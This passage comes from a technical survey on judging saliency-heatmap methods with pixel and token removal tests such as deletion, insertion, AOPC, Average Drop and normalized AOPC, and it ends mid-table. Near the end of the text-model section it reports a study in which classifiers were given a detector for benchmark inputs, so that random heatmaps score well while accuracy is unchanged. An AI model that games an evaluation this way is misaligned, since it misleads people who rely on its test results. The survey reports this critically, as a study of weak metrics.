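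Methods that build heatmaps by removing pixels have an advantage on this test, but they don't always win. RISE, which makes its heatmaps from randomly masked images, lost to Integrated Gradients on two of the four networks that Møller and colleagues tested. On one of those two, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt, the result depended on the fill. The score was the insertion area minus the deletion area. RISE won when insertion and deletion used the same fill, whether noise (0.266 against 0.138), zeros (0.267 against 0.191) or blur (0.198 against 0.160). With the standard mix of blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, Integrated Gradients won by 0.332 to 0.253. Møller and colleagues call the ranking stable based on the three single fills, but their main comparison uses the mix.

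A tester could measure the effect of using the same fill in the heatmap method and the test by computing one method's heatmaps with two different fills and scoring each set with both fills.

### Average Drop and the Fake-CAM heatmap

Average Drop is a removal score that doesn't use a ranking. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) used it in *Grad-CAM++* to compare Grad-CAM with their refinement of it. The tester multiplies the image by the heatmap, which darkens unmarked areas, and records how far the network's confidence falls. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%, and lower is better. Average Increase, a companion score, is the share of images on which confidence rises.

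Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, builds its heatmaps in nearly the same way that Average Drop tests them. It multiplies the image by each of the network's feature maps in turn and weights each map by the resulting confidence. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) compared class activation mapping methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six networks. Score-CAM had the lowest Average Drop of the real methods on every network, often by a wide margin. On ResNet-101 it scored 7.2%, against 11.4% for the runner-up. Its deletion scores were much closer to those of its rivals. It narrowly lost on ResNet-101, by 14.6% to 14.3%, and won on ResNet-50 by only 13.3% to 14.1%. Score-CAM is strong by most measures, but its lead is largest on Average Drop, the score that most resembles its own procedure.

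Poppi and colleagues also built a deliberately useless heatmap, Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left corner. Multiplying an image by it leaves all but one pixel unchanged. The table gives the results for two of the six networks, in per cent.

| Network and heatmap | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
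|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.5 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 19.6 |
| VGG-16, Score-CAM | 26.1 | 24.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-101, Fake-CAM | 0.36 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-101, Grad-CAM | 29.4 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 47.5 |
| ResNet-101, Score-CAM | 7.2 | 47.9 | 14.6 | 59.6 |

Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks, because the score doesn't penalise a heatmap for marking the whole picture. It had the best Average Increase on four, with Score-CAM ahead on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, although Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM was best on all six. Fake-CAM's Average Increase is close to half on every network, probably because blanking one corner pixel moves the confidence up or down almost at random.

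Fake-CAM had the worst deletion score on all six networks, usually more than twice that of the worst real method. Deletion needs a ranking, and Fake-CAM gives nearly every pixel the same value, so the removal order depends on how the code breaks ties. Fake-CAM also had the worst insertion score on five networks, but on VGG-16 it beat three real methods, including Grad-CAM. An arbitrary order should not beat them, so either those three methods' heatmaps were very poor or the insertion score was unreliable on that network. Fake-CAM is therefore strong evidence against Average Drop and Average Increase, but not against pixel-flipping.

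### Smooth heatmaps, scattered heatmaps and the network

Earlier experiments found that scattered pixels and solid blocks damage an image differently even when they cover the same area. Which shape scores better also depends on the network. RISE and Grad-CAM++ produce smooth blobs, while Integrated Gradients and gradient saliency tend to produce scattered dots. The next table gives insertion minus deletion scores from Møller and colleagues, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images.

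| Heatmap method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |

On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both smooth methods beat both scattered ones. On ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, Integrated Gradients beat both smooth methods. Møller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that smooth heatmaps suit the two older networks and work badly for the other two because those process images in patches. They also cite research that attributes noisy gradients in convolutional networks to pooling layers. If that is right, gradient heatmaps are less faithful on those networks, and their lower test scores are accurate.

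They also tried FORgrad, a filter that removes fine-grained noise from gradient heatmaps. It raised the score of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 from 0.397 to 0.407, a gain of about 0.01. They report a larger gain because they start from 0.374, which is the method's average over all four networks. For gradient saliency, the filtered score of 0.308 would be a loss, since the unfiltered heatmaps scored 0.396 on ResNet-50. These results are weak evidence about whether smoothing helps.

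Running the borrowed masks of Brocki and Chung on each network would show how much of a score comes from shape alone.

### Heatmaps that depend on the class

A removal test records the output for one class, so it can favour heatmaps computed from that class's score, such as those from Grad-CAM and LRP. Attention maps, which show how strongly the parts of a transformer's input draw on one another, are the same for every class. In a picture of a dog and a cat, an attention map may mark both animals, while a heatmap for "dog" can concentrate on the dog. Following the "dog" heatmap then takes fewer removals to lower the probability of "dog".

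Poolpol and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in a study of breast MRI scans. They averaged each method's heatmaps over the three possible answers (no lesion, benign and malignant), which gave one heatmap per scan, as with attention maps. For these averaged versions, they also used the absolute values of the gradients instead of only the positive ones. The table gives the scores with attention masking as the removal method.

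| Heatmap | Deletion, one class | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, one class | Insertion, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |

The two plain attention methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, scored 0.407 and 0.413 on deletion and 0.562 and 0.565 on insertion. Random order scored 0.512 on deletion and 0.505 on insertion. When given the class, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were clearly better than the attention maps. Without the class, gradient attention rollout matched them on deletion and Grad-CAM was worse. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the lead came from knowing the class rather than from how the methods compute heatmaps.

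Grad-SAM weights attention maps by class gradients, but it did no better than plain attention on deletion, so using class information does not guarantee a better score. Averaging improved Grad-SAM slightly.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the averaged versions also used absolute gradients. Grad-CAM normally discards negative contributions, so absolute gradients may have harmed it even without the averaging. Averaging without absolute gradients would separate the two effects. The small test set and weak model add to the uncertainty.

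Whether the advantage is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a radiologist wants to know why the network classified a scan as malignant, a heatmap for "malignant" is a better answer than a general attention map, and the test should score it higher. If a researcher claims that combining gradients with attention traces the network's processing more accurately, a fair comparison gives both methods the same information about the class.

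### Searching for the best ranking

A researcher can search directly for the ranking with the best score instead of designing a heatmap method and testing it afterwards. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, identify two properties that make this search practical. The score must depend only on the ranking of the features, and it must be a sum with one term per step, where each term depends only on the features ranked so far. They prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the difference between them have both properties.

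An exhaustive search would have to try every ranking, and just ten regions have 3,628,800 rankings. Beam search builds rankings one region at a time and keeps only the few best partial rankings at each step. With ten regions and five partial rankings kept at each step, it needs at most 235 model runs when it scores rankings by insertion.

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C, and a model outputs 0.1 when all three are hidden. The output is 0.4 when only A is visible and 0.1 when only B or only C is visible. It is still 0.4 when A is visible with one of the others, but 0.9 when B and C are both visible, with or without A.

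1. A search that keeps one partial ranking starts with A, because it gives the highest output.
2. It can then only add B or C to A. The final ranking A, B, C has an insertion score of 0.45.
3. A search that keeps two also keeps B (or C, which is tied).
4. At the next step it finds that B and C together give 0.9. It ends with the ranking B, C, A, which scores 0.50, the best possible.

The search can miss the best ranking if it keeps too few candidates, and it has to run again for each image. The values in the resulting heatmap are meaningful only as a ranking.

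### Training a network on the score

Møller and colleagues avoid the search at test time by training a second network, the mask network, to produce heatmaps for a finished classifier. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains as follows:

1. The mask network gives every pixel of a training image a score.
2. The procedure draws a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-scored pixels, and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blur, chosen at random.
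3. The classifier processes the incomplete image and returns the probability of the class it had originally predicted.
4. The training adjusts the mask network so that this probability rises.

This maximises the insertion score because the area under the curve is an average over all values of $k$. For an image with $d$ pixels,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_c\left(x_{\text{top }k}\right) = \mathbb{E}_k\left[f_c\left(x_{\text{top }k}\right)\right]$$

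where $x_{\text{top }k}$ is the image with only its $k$ highest-scored pixels visible and $f_c$ is the probability of the original class.

Sorting makes training difficult because a small change in one pixel's score usually leaves the top $k$ pixels the same, which gives no signal about which way to move the score. Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores before sorting them, and it replaces the sharp cut after rank $k$ with a smooth curve when it calculates the adjustments.

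*Learn to Rank* presents a similar method called AHA, which trains on the deletion and insertion scores together. It gives each region a share of every place in the ranking instead of one definite place. If two regions have similar scores, the first might have 70% of first place and the second 30%. The first removal step then replaces 70% of the first region's content and 30% of the second's. These shares change smoothly with the scores, so training can use their gradients. AHA can also refine its heatmap with a few training steps on the test image.

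Ra-NEM had the highest score on three of the four networks, with 0.607 on ResNet-50, 0.468 on ConvNeXt and 0.506 on the vision transformer. On VGG-16 it came fifth, with 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. Its lead over RISE on ResNet-50 is small. RISE scored 0.568 there, while five separate training runs of Ra-NEM scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below 0.607.

Its scores changed little when the test used a different fill from training. Møller and colleagues also trained versions for ConvNeXt, each with a single fill, and tested them with the usual blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. The version trained only on noise scored 0.465, almost the same as the one trained on all three fills.

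### When the score is the target

Møller and colleagues argue that if the curves define a desirable kind of faithfulness, then optimising them directly is the principled way to get good heatmaps, and other methods pursue the same goal only indirectly. They add that many methods already look for a small set of pixels that preserves the output, and that the insertion score extends this aim to sets of every size. On this view, Ra-NEM gains no unfair advantage by training on the score.

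If the score is only a proxy for faithfulness, a heatmap can score highly by exploiting the differences between the two. *Learn to Rank* trains on the score but calls deletion and insertion "proxy measures", and warns that training on individual pixels could exploit fine patterns to which a particular architecture is vulnerable. AHA therefore ranks whole regions during training, varies their size and position, and penalises isolated peaks. These precautions would make no sense if the score defined faithfulness, because a pattern that made the output collapse would then be the best possible explanation.

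Changing the test should show how much of a method's lead depends on the score used. *Learn to Rank* compares AHA, without refinement, with three methods that remove a transformer's patches. ViT-CX and TIS build heatmaps from the output's response to missing patches, while MDA searches for the patch order with the best deletion and insertion scores for each image. The scores in the table are gaps between two curves, so higher is better. The first two columns use the 5,000 images selected by MDA's own protocol, and the third uses all 50,000 validation images.

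| Method | MDA's protocol | ROAD's linear fill | Average of black, mean colour and blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 | 0.396 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.496 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.456 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.473 |

MDA beats TIS only under the protocol it optimises. AHA leads TIS by 0.151 on that protocol but by only 0.012 with ROAD's fill, and it trails on the full set of images. With three refinement steps, it leads there too, at 0.527. TIS's scores barely change between the first two columns, so ROAD's fill does not simply compress all differences. Much of the advantage of the two optimising methods therefore seems to come from the particular test. *Learn to Rank* emphasises that AHA still ranks first with ROAD's fill, but a lead of 0.012 is weak support for AHA.

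In another *Learn to Rank* experiment, an explainer trained for one vision transformer produced heatmaps for a second without any adjustment. It scored 0.650, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained on the second network and 0.624 for MDA, which had searched using that network. The paper reasonably suggests that related networks rely on similar evidence. But the explainer may have learned mostly where objects are, which would earn a high score on almost any good classifier. The paper treats AHA's success at outlining objects as a strength, although this is a poor test of faithfulness.

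Møller and colleagues tried to rule out this possibility for Ra-NEM by scrambling the classifier's weights. The heatmaps became almost unrelated to the originals, with an average rank correlation of 0.051. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mask network takes the classifier's internal signals as input, and scrambling them would disrupt even a mask network that had learned only to outline objects.

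An experiment with a planted shortcut gives clearer evidence. The AHA paper retrained a vision transformer on ImageNet with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses. The retrained network recognised every sunglasses picture that had the circle. An explainer trained on the original network marked the usual features of sunglasses instead of the circle, but its heatmap shifted towards the circle with each refinement step. This supports optimising the score for the network and image being explained. It also shows that a trained explainer can produce a plausible heatmap that misses what the network uses.

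### LRP and the test its inventors designed

Five of LRP's six inventors also developed region perturbation, and LRP won the method's first comparison. Samek and colleagues argue that the test only assumes that a good heatmap ranks regions by relevance, not that it follows LRP's conservation rule, which makes the pixel scores add up to the output. They are right, because changing the sum of the scores doesn't affect the result if the ranking stays the same. For example, if a heatmap gives four regions the scores 5, 1, 0 and −3, cubing the scores changes their sum from 3 to 99 but leaves the ranking and the AOPC the same. Conservation itself therefore doesn't improve LRP's result.

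Samek and colleagues add that the set-up slightly disfavours LRP, which was designed for yes-or-no classifiers, where an output of zero means maximal uncertainty. The networks in the comparison had learned only to give the correct class the highest score, so a neutral image may have a positive score. If a neutral image scores 4 for "dog" and a photograph scores 10, LRP divides all 10 among the pixels, although the photograph scores only 6 more than the neutral image. Samek and colleagues wanted to test unmodified models built by other researchers, so they did not retrain the networks.

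Neither argument rules out a broader advantage. Random fill favours heatmaps that mark regions which matter however they change, and Samek and colleagues acknowledge that gradient saliency addresses a slightly different problem. Their test therefore measures what LRP was designed to show. That is legitimate if users want to know the same thing, but it makes LRP's win over saliency less surprising.

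They also favoured LRP because its heatmaps were less complex. On the ImageNet photographs, the average PNG file was 154 kilobytes for LRP, 164 for deconvolution and 177 for gradient saliency. File size does not show what the network used, and Fake-CAM's heatmaps would have made smaller files than all three.

Papers often introduce both a heatmap method and the test used to judge it, as with RISE and the deletion and insertion scores. The paper that introduced Grad-CAM++ also introduced Average Drop, on which Grad-CAM++ scored 36.8% on ImageNet against 46.6% for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Poppi and colleagues later found that Grad-CAM++ also beat Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion on all six networks they tested, so its advantage was not limited to the score introduced with it.

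Later evidence on LRP is more mixed. In the example from Blücher and colleagues, LRP beat gradient saliency in all four set-ups, so this part of the original result does not depend on the first set-up. But Integrated Gradients, which the 2015 comparison did not include, beat LRP in two of the four.

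## Running the test on text and transformer models

A language model reads text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a heatmap gives each token a score. The tester removes tokens in order of score and tracks the output, as with pixels. Most language models accept texts of different lengths, so the tester can delete a token entirely, but this also changes the input in other ways.

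### Removing one word from a sentence

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the tester removes "not" from "The film was not good".

| Way of removing "not" | What the model receives | Place of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The, film, was, good | Fourth |
| Mask or padding token | The, film, was, a placeholder, good | Fifth |
| Zero embedding | The, film, was, a vector of zeros, good | Fifth |
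| Hiding from attention | The, film, was, good, with the fourth place skipped | Fifth |

Deleting a word moves every later word forward. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" also leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the probability of "negative" falls because the input contains new evidence for "positive" as well as less evidence for "negative". Deleting "film" instead would leave the ungrammatical "The was not good".

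A mask token suits models such as BERT, which learned by predicting hidden words. The model may infer the missing word from the rest of the sentence, much as inpainting fills a hole in a picture. Padding tokens normally bring short texts to a common length, and the software hides them from attention. If the tester inserts one without hiding it, the model must process a token it never learned to interpret.

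One way to remove a word is to replace its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, with zeros. No real token has an all-zero embedding, and in models that add position information separately, the slot still carries the word's position in the sentence. Another way is to hide the token from attention, which leaves a detectable gap, as in image transformers.

The ways to remove a token depend on the model. *Normalized AOPC* replaces tokens with the mask token, except in GPT-2, which has neither a mask nor a padding token. For GPT-2 it uses the end-of-sequence token, which marks boundaries between documents in the training data. Comparing GPT-2 with BERT in this set-up therefore also compares two replacement tokens. State-space models such as Mamba update a running summary of the text token by token and have no attention weights to block, so the tester has to delete or replace tokens.

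### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common scores for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the tokens that the heatmap ranks highest, and $m(x)_j$ the probability of the class $j$ that the model predicts for the full text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

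$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the top-ranked tokens. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency. Suppose the classifier gives "The film was not good" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Without "not" and "good" the probability is 0.55, and with only those two words it is 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.02.

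Comprehensiveness is the fall in output after a most-relevant-first run removes the top-ranked share of the tokens. Sufficiency is the fall after a least-relevant-first run removes all the others. DeYoung and colleagues set the share to the average length of the passages people had marked in each data set. They also report an average, called AOPC, over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

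For a text of 100 tokens, the comprehensiveness score of DeYoung and colleagues samples the MoRF curve between 1 and 50 removals, and their sufficiency score samples the LeRF curve between 50 and 99. *Normalized AOPC* uses the same names for scores that follow both curves from the first token to the last. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) under its definitions but not under those of DeYoung and colleagues, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

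In their tests on full-text articles about medical trials, attention weights agreed with the human markings far better than gradients or LIME did (0.506 against 0.016 and 0.014, where 1 is perfect agreement). But removing the tokens with the highest attention changed the model's probability by −0.002, about the same as removing random tokens (−0.001). The attention heatmap therefore seems plausible to people but not faithful to the model. However, the model was weak, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) of only 0.429, and its probability barely changed whichever tokens were removed.

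The two scores can also rank methods differently. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, attention did better than random order on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 against 0.487).

### The best possible score depends on the model

Researchers also use AOPC to argue that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. *Normalized AOPC* found eleven studies at leading venues that compare scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. It uses four small models to show how such comparisons can mislead. Each model reads four features and outputs 1.0 when all are present, and its score is the average fall in output over the four removals.

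| How the model computes its output | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the features with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds the features with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Gives 0.7 if feature 1 or 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 or 4 is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Gives 0.7 only if features 1 and 2 are both present, plus 0.3 only if 3 and 4 both are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

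A perfectly correct heatmap scores 0.75 on the model that spreads its weights and 0.90 on the one that concentrates them, so the difference does not reflect the quality of the heatmaps. Scores differ even more between the models with "or" and "both" rules, where the worst possible ranking for the "both" model scores higher than the best possible ranking for the "or" model. The "or" model behaves like the network that recognises a bicycle from either wheel, and the "both" model like the network that needs both wheels.

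The proposed repair rescales each score between the lowest and highest values that any removal order can reach for that model $f$ and that input $x$:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}(f,x)}{\text{AOPC}_{\uparrow}(f,x) - \text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}(f,x)}$$

Suppose a heatmap for the concentrated model wrongly ranks the feature with weight 0.2 above the one with weight 0.7. The falls are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so the heatmap's AOPC is 0.775, higher than the 0.75 of the perfect heatmap for the other weighted model. After normalization, that perfect heatmap scores 1 and the flawed one scores (0.775 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.77.

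### Finding the limits

An exact search computes AOPC for every possible removal order. A text of 12 tokens has about 479 million orders, but these produce only 4,096 different altered texts, so a program that stores the model's outputs runs the model only once per altered text. The number of altered texts doubles with every extra token, which makes an exact search infeasible for ordinary documents.

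*Normalized AOPC* therefore also uses beam search, the step-by-step method that Zhou and Shah used to find high-scoring rankings. It runs the search twice, keeping the partial orders with the largest total fall to find the upper limit and those with the smallest to find the lower one. The search can miss the true extremes, which makes the estimated range too narrow, so a heatmap can score above 1 or below 0.

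To choose how many partial orders to keep, the tester starts with one and doubles the number until the limits stop changing. Five were enough for most data sets. With five, testing BERT on a high-end graphics processor took about a minute for a 100-token text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. News-topic classifiers on the AG-News data set needed 1,000 partial orders. By the paper's formula, that means about 1.4 million model runs for a 37-word text, the median length in that set. The paper suggests, but does not test, that these models rely on words that matter only in combination, which a search that keeps few partial orders misses.

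### What normalization changes

The experiments covered twelve language models and eight heatmap methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest reachable AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

The next table shows the Kendall correlation between rankings before and after normalization on longer texts. A correlation of 1 means the ranking stayed the same.

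| Data set | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Heatmap methods, comprehensiveness | Heatmap methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changes the ranking of models more than the ranking of heatmap methods. The paper calls this pattern consistent across all data sets, but the ranking of models by sufficiency did not change on SNLI, and their ranking by comprehensiveness changed only a little on the three review data sets. Normalization therefore matters most for sufficiency and for AG-News.

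For a single model and text, normalization can't change the order of heatmap methods, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. The small changes in the table come from averaging over texts, which each have their own limits. A tester comparing methods on one model can usually skip the extra computation.

Normalization also had less effect on long texts. If one token decides the whole output, removing it first gives the highest possible AOPC, 1, and removing it last gives the lowest, $1/N$ for a text of $N$ tokens. The lower limit is 0.2 for five tokens but 0.01 for a hundred, so for long texts the limits tend towards 0 and 1 whatever the model.

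Large differences between models remained. With DecompX, a heatmap method for transformers, the normalized comprehensiveness on Yelp was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. The paper suggests that RoBERTa fits the assumptions of heatmap methods less well. Another possible explanation is that the search for the most damaging removal order, which sets the upper limit, may find patterns of mask tokens that confuse the model without removing much evidence. A faithful heatmap would not reproduce these patterns, so it would get a low normalized score.

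### Masked text is unfamiliar too

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, tested whether this kind of confusion occurs. Models such as RoBERTa usually learn language with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, and they may forget how to handle the mask token when developers fine-tune them on complete texts for a particular task. A removal test masks up to 100% of the tokens.

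The simplest check masked every token. This leaves only the length of the text, so a model that handles masking properly should do at least as well as always choosing the most common class. RoBERTa models with ordinary training did worse, so the mask tokens had pushed them towards wrong answers. A removal test would count this effect as lost evidence.

The remedy, masked fine-tuning, changes the task training:

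1. Leave half of the texts in each training batch intact.
2. For each text in the other half, draw a masking rate between 0% and 100%.
3. Mask that share of its tokens at random.
4. Use both intact and masked texts to decide when to stop training.

This method extends the counterfactual training of Hase and colleagues, which removed a few fixed shares of the tokens. Across 16 data sets, accuracy on complete texts did not fall on average, but training took about twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial reasoning tasks, some runs of the larger model failed to converge.

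Madsen and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. A statistical test consistently found no difference only after masked fine-tuning. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar to the model, and the test did find a difference on a few data sets when every token was masked. The check is still useful for masks that follow a heatmap, because training uses random masks and a heatmap removes tokens systematically.

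They then measured faithfulness as the area between the random curve and the heatmap's curve, recomputing the heatmap after each step. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, leave-one-out (the text version of occlusion) scored 51.6 with signed values and 16.6 with absolute values. Integrated Gradients scored 31.8 and 13.7, respectively. Signed gradient times input scored −3.7, worse than random. A beam search for the best removal order scored 56.4.

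Madsen and colleagues expected leave-one-out and beam search to do best because the model handles masks properly after masked fine-tuning. But both methods also use the same fill as the test, which would favour them on any model. Madsen and colleagues did not compare the results with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid for models trained that way. The evidence that masked fine-tuning makes the test more valid is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes heatmaps more faithful.

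Like counterfactual training, the method needs the developer's cooperation before deployment, and it can't be applied directly to models like GPT-2 that have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding such a token when training these models, or telling a chat model in the prompt that some of the text is redacted. They tried neither in these experiments.

A model can also be trained to respond to incomplete texts in ways that raise a heatmap's score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gave text classifiers a procedure that includes a detector for the kinds of input the benchmark uses. On articles about medical trials, the comprehensiveness of a random heatmap rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2%. The random heatmap then beat attention and gradients, which both scored 0.61. A high comprehensiveness score can therefore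 come entirely from how a model reacts to missing text.

### Tests on language and state-space models

*MambaLRP* ran the removal test on Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across four text classification data sets. It perturbed tokens in both orders and recorded the logit of the predicted class. It also used the test to check the design of its heatmap method, which has a special rule for each of three parts of the network. Without the rule for the state-space part, the ABPC on SST-2 fell from 1.978 to 0.577. Removing each of the other two rules in turn lowered it only to 1.721 and 1.943.

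Some newer work claims faithfulness for text without removing tokens. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, introduced DynamicLRP, a version of LRP that works on a network's individual mathematical operations, so it needs no special code for each architecture. They ran perturbation curves only on image networks. For text, they checked whether the highest-scored token lay within the answer that a question-answering model picked out of a passage. It did in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large.

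This resembles comparing an image heatmap with the outline of the object. These models answer by choosing a start and an end position in the passage, so a heatmap that marked only those positions would get a perfect score without explaining why the model chose them. Mamba appears in the paper only in a count of operations that the software supports, which does not measure how faithful Mamba's heatmaps are.

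### When the output is a whole answer

A classifier gives one number per class, but a chat model writes an answer token by token. One solution is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model still finds it after the removal. For an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and an altered input $x'$, the mean log-likelihood is

$$\ell(x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\left(y_t \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

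Perplexity is $\exp(-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the mean log-likelihood of the answer's words, so a higher value means that the model gives the answer a lower probability. Suppose the answer is "It is in France", and the model gives each of the four words a probability of 0.9. Removing "France" from the source text lowers the probability of the last word to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. The mean log-likelihood falls from −0.11 to −0.65, and perplexity rises from 1.11 to 1.92. Perplexity would rise less for a longer answer with more filler words. The earlier words of the answer also remain in the model's input, so if the answer mentions France twice, the model can predict the second mention from the first.

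Filler words keep some likelihood even when the model receives no useful input. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by rescaling the likelihood of the model's own answer so that the original image scores 100 and a blank one scores 0. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, and removed pixels instead of words. Removing the top 5% of pixels from captioned photographs lowered the answer's score to 71.0 with their own heatmap method and to 76.4 with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers.

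The insertion results are harder to interpret. On another image set, OpenPSG, restoring the top 5% of pixels to a blank canvas gave scores between −2.7 and −11.8 for all seven methods, meaning that the original answer became less likely than with the blank canvas alone. The restored fragments may have misled the model, so the early part of an insertion curve is weak evidence about which pixels support an answer.

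The alternative is to let the model write a new answer after each removal and compare it with the old one. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, using the language model Llama 3.1-8B and 350 questions about short passages. They hid 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the passage's tokens from attention, because deleting them would have shifted the positions of the rest. They measured the new answers in several ways, including perplexity and ROUGE-L, which scores the word sequence two texts share. For each measure they computed the symmetric relevance gain, the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves.

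MACS, the paper's own method, scores a passage token by how consistently it receives strong attention across the model's layers. AtMan weakens the attention to each token in turn and records the effect on the output. The first column of results shows how well the scores match the location of the correct answer in the passage, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Heatmap method | Agreement with the answer's location | Gap in ROUGE-L (higher is better) | Gap in perplexity (lower is better) |
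|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | −0.118 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | −0.126 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | −0.021 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | −0.039 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 | about 0 |

Lan and colleagues report that MACS and AttnLRP are within each other's margins of error on both removal measures. AtMan locates the answer better than attention rollout but has a smaller gap on both removal measures, which is another reason not to replace a removal test with a check of whether the heatmap locates the answer. AtMan did poorly even though it builds its heatmaps by suppressing attention, much as the test does.

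When a test compares newly written answers, ROUGE-L falls if the model rephrases a correct one. Lan and colleagues therefore also report a measure of similarity in meaning, on which MACS and AttnLRP again scored almost the same (0.205 and 0.210). Perplexity computed on the new answer can stay low even when that answer is wrong. For example, a model that has lost the evidence for "France" may confidently write "Spain". Computing the likelihood of the original answer avoids this error, and image tests follow the original class for the same reason.

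## Do different versions of the test agree?

A paper that proposes a heatmap method usually reports one ranking of methods, based on one fill, one removal order and one step size. That ranking is useful only if other reasonable choices would give a similar one.

### Reliability tests from psychology

Psychologists can't look up a person's true level of anxiety, but they can check whether an anxiety questionnaire gives consistent results. An inconsistent questionnaire can't be accurate, although a consistent one may still measure the wrong thing. Tomsett and colleagues applied the same reasoning to removal tests. They treated each image as a rater of several heatmap methods, with AOPC or another score as the rating scale.

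They used one network and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 86% of which the network classified correctly. They compared gradient saliency, gradient times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a close relative of LRP), with an edge detector as a baseline. For AOPC they removed up to 100 single pixels, about a tenth of the image. They also computed faithfulness, the correlation between the pixels' heatmap scores and the drops in output when each pixel is changed on its own.

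Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the images agree on the ranking of heatmap methods:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement that random rankings would produce. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random.

| Score | Alpha, mean-colour fill | Alpha, random colours |
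|---|---|---|
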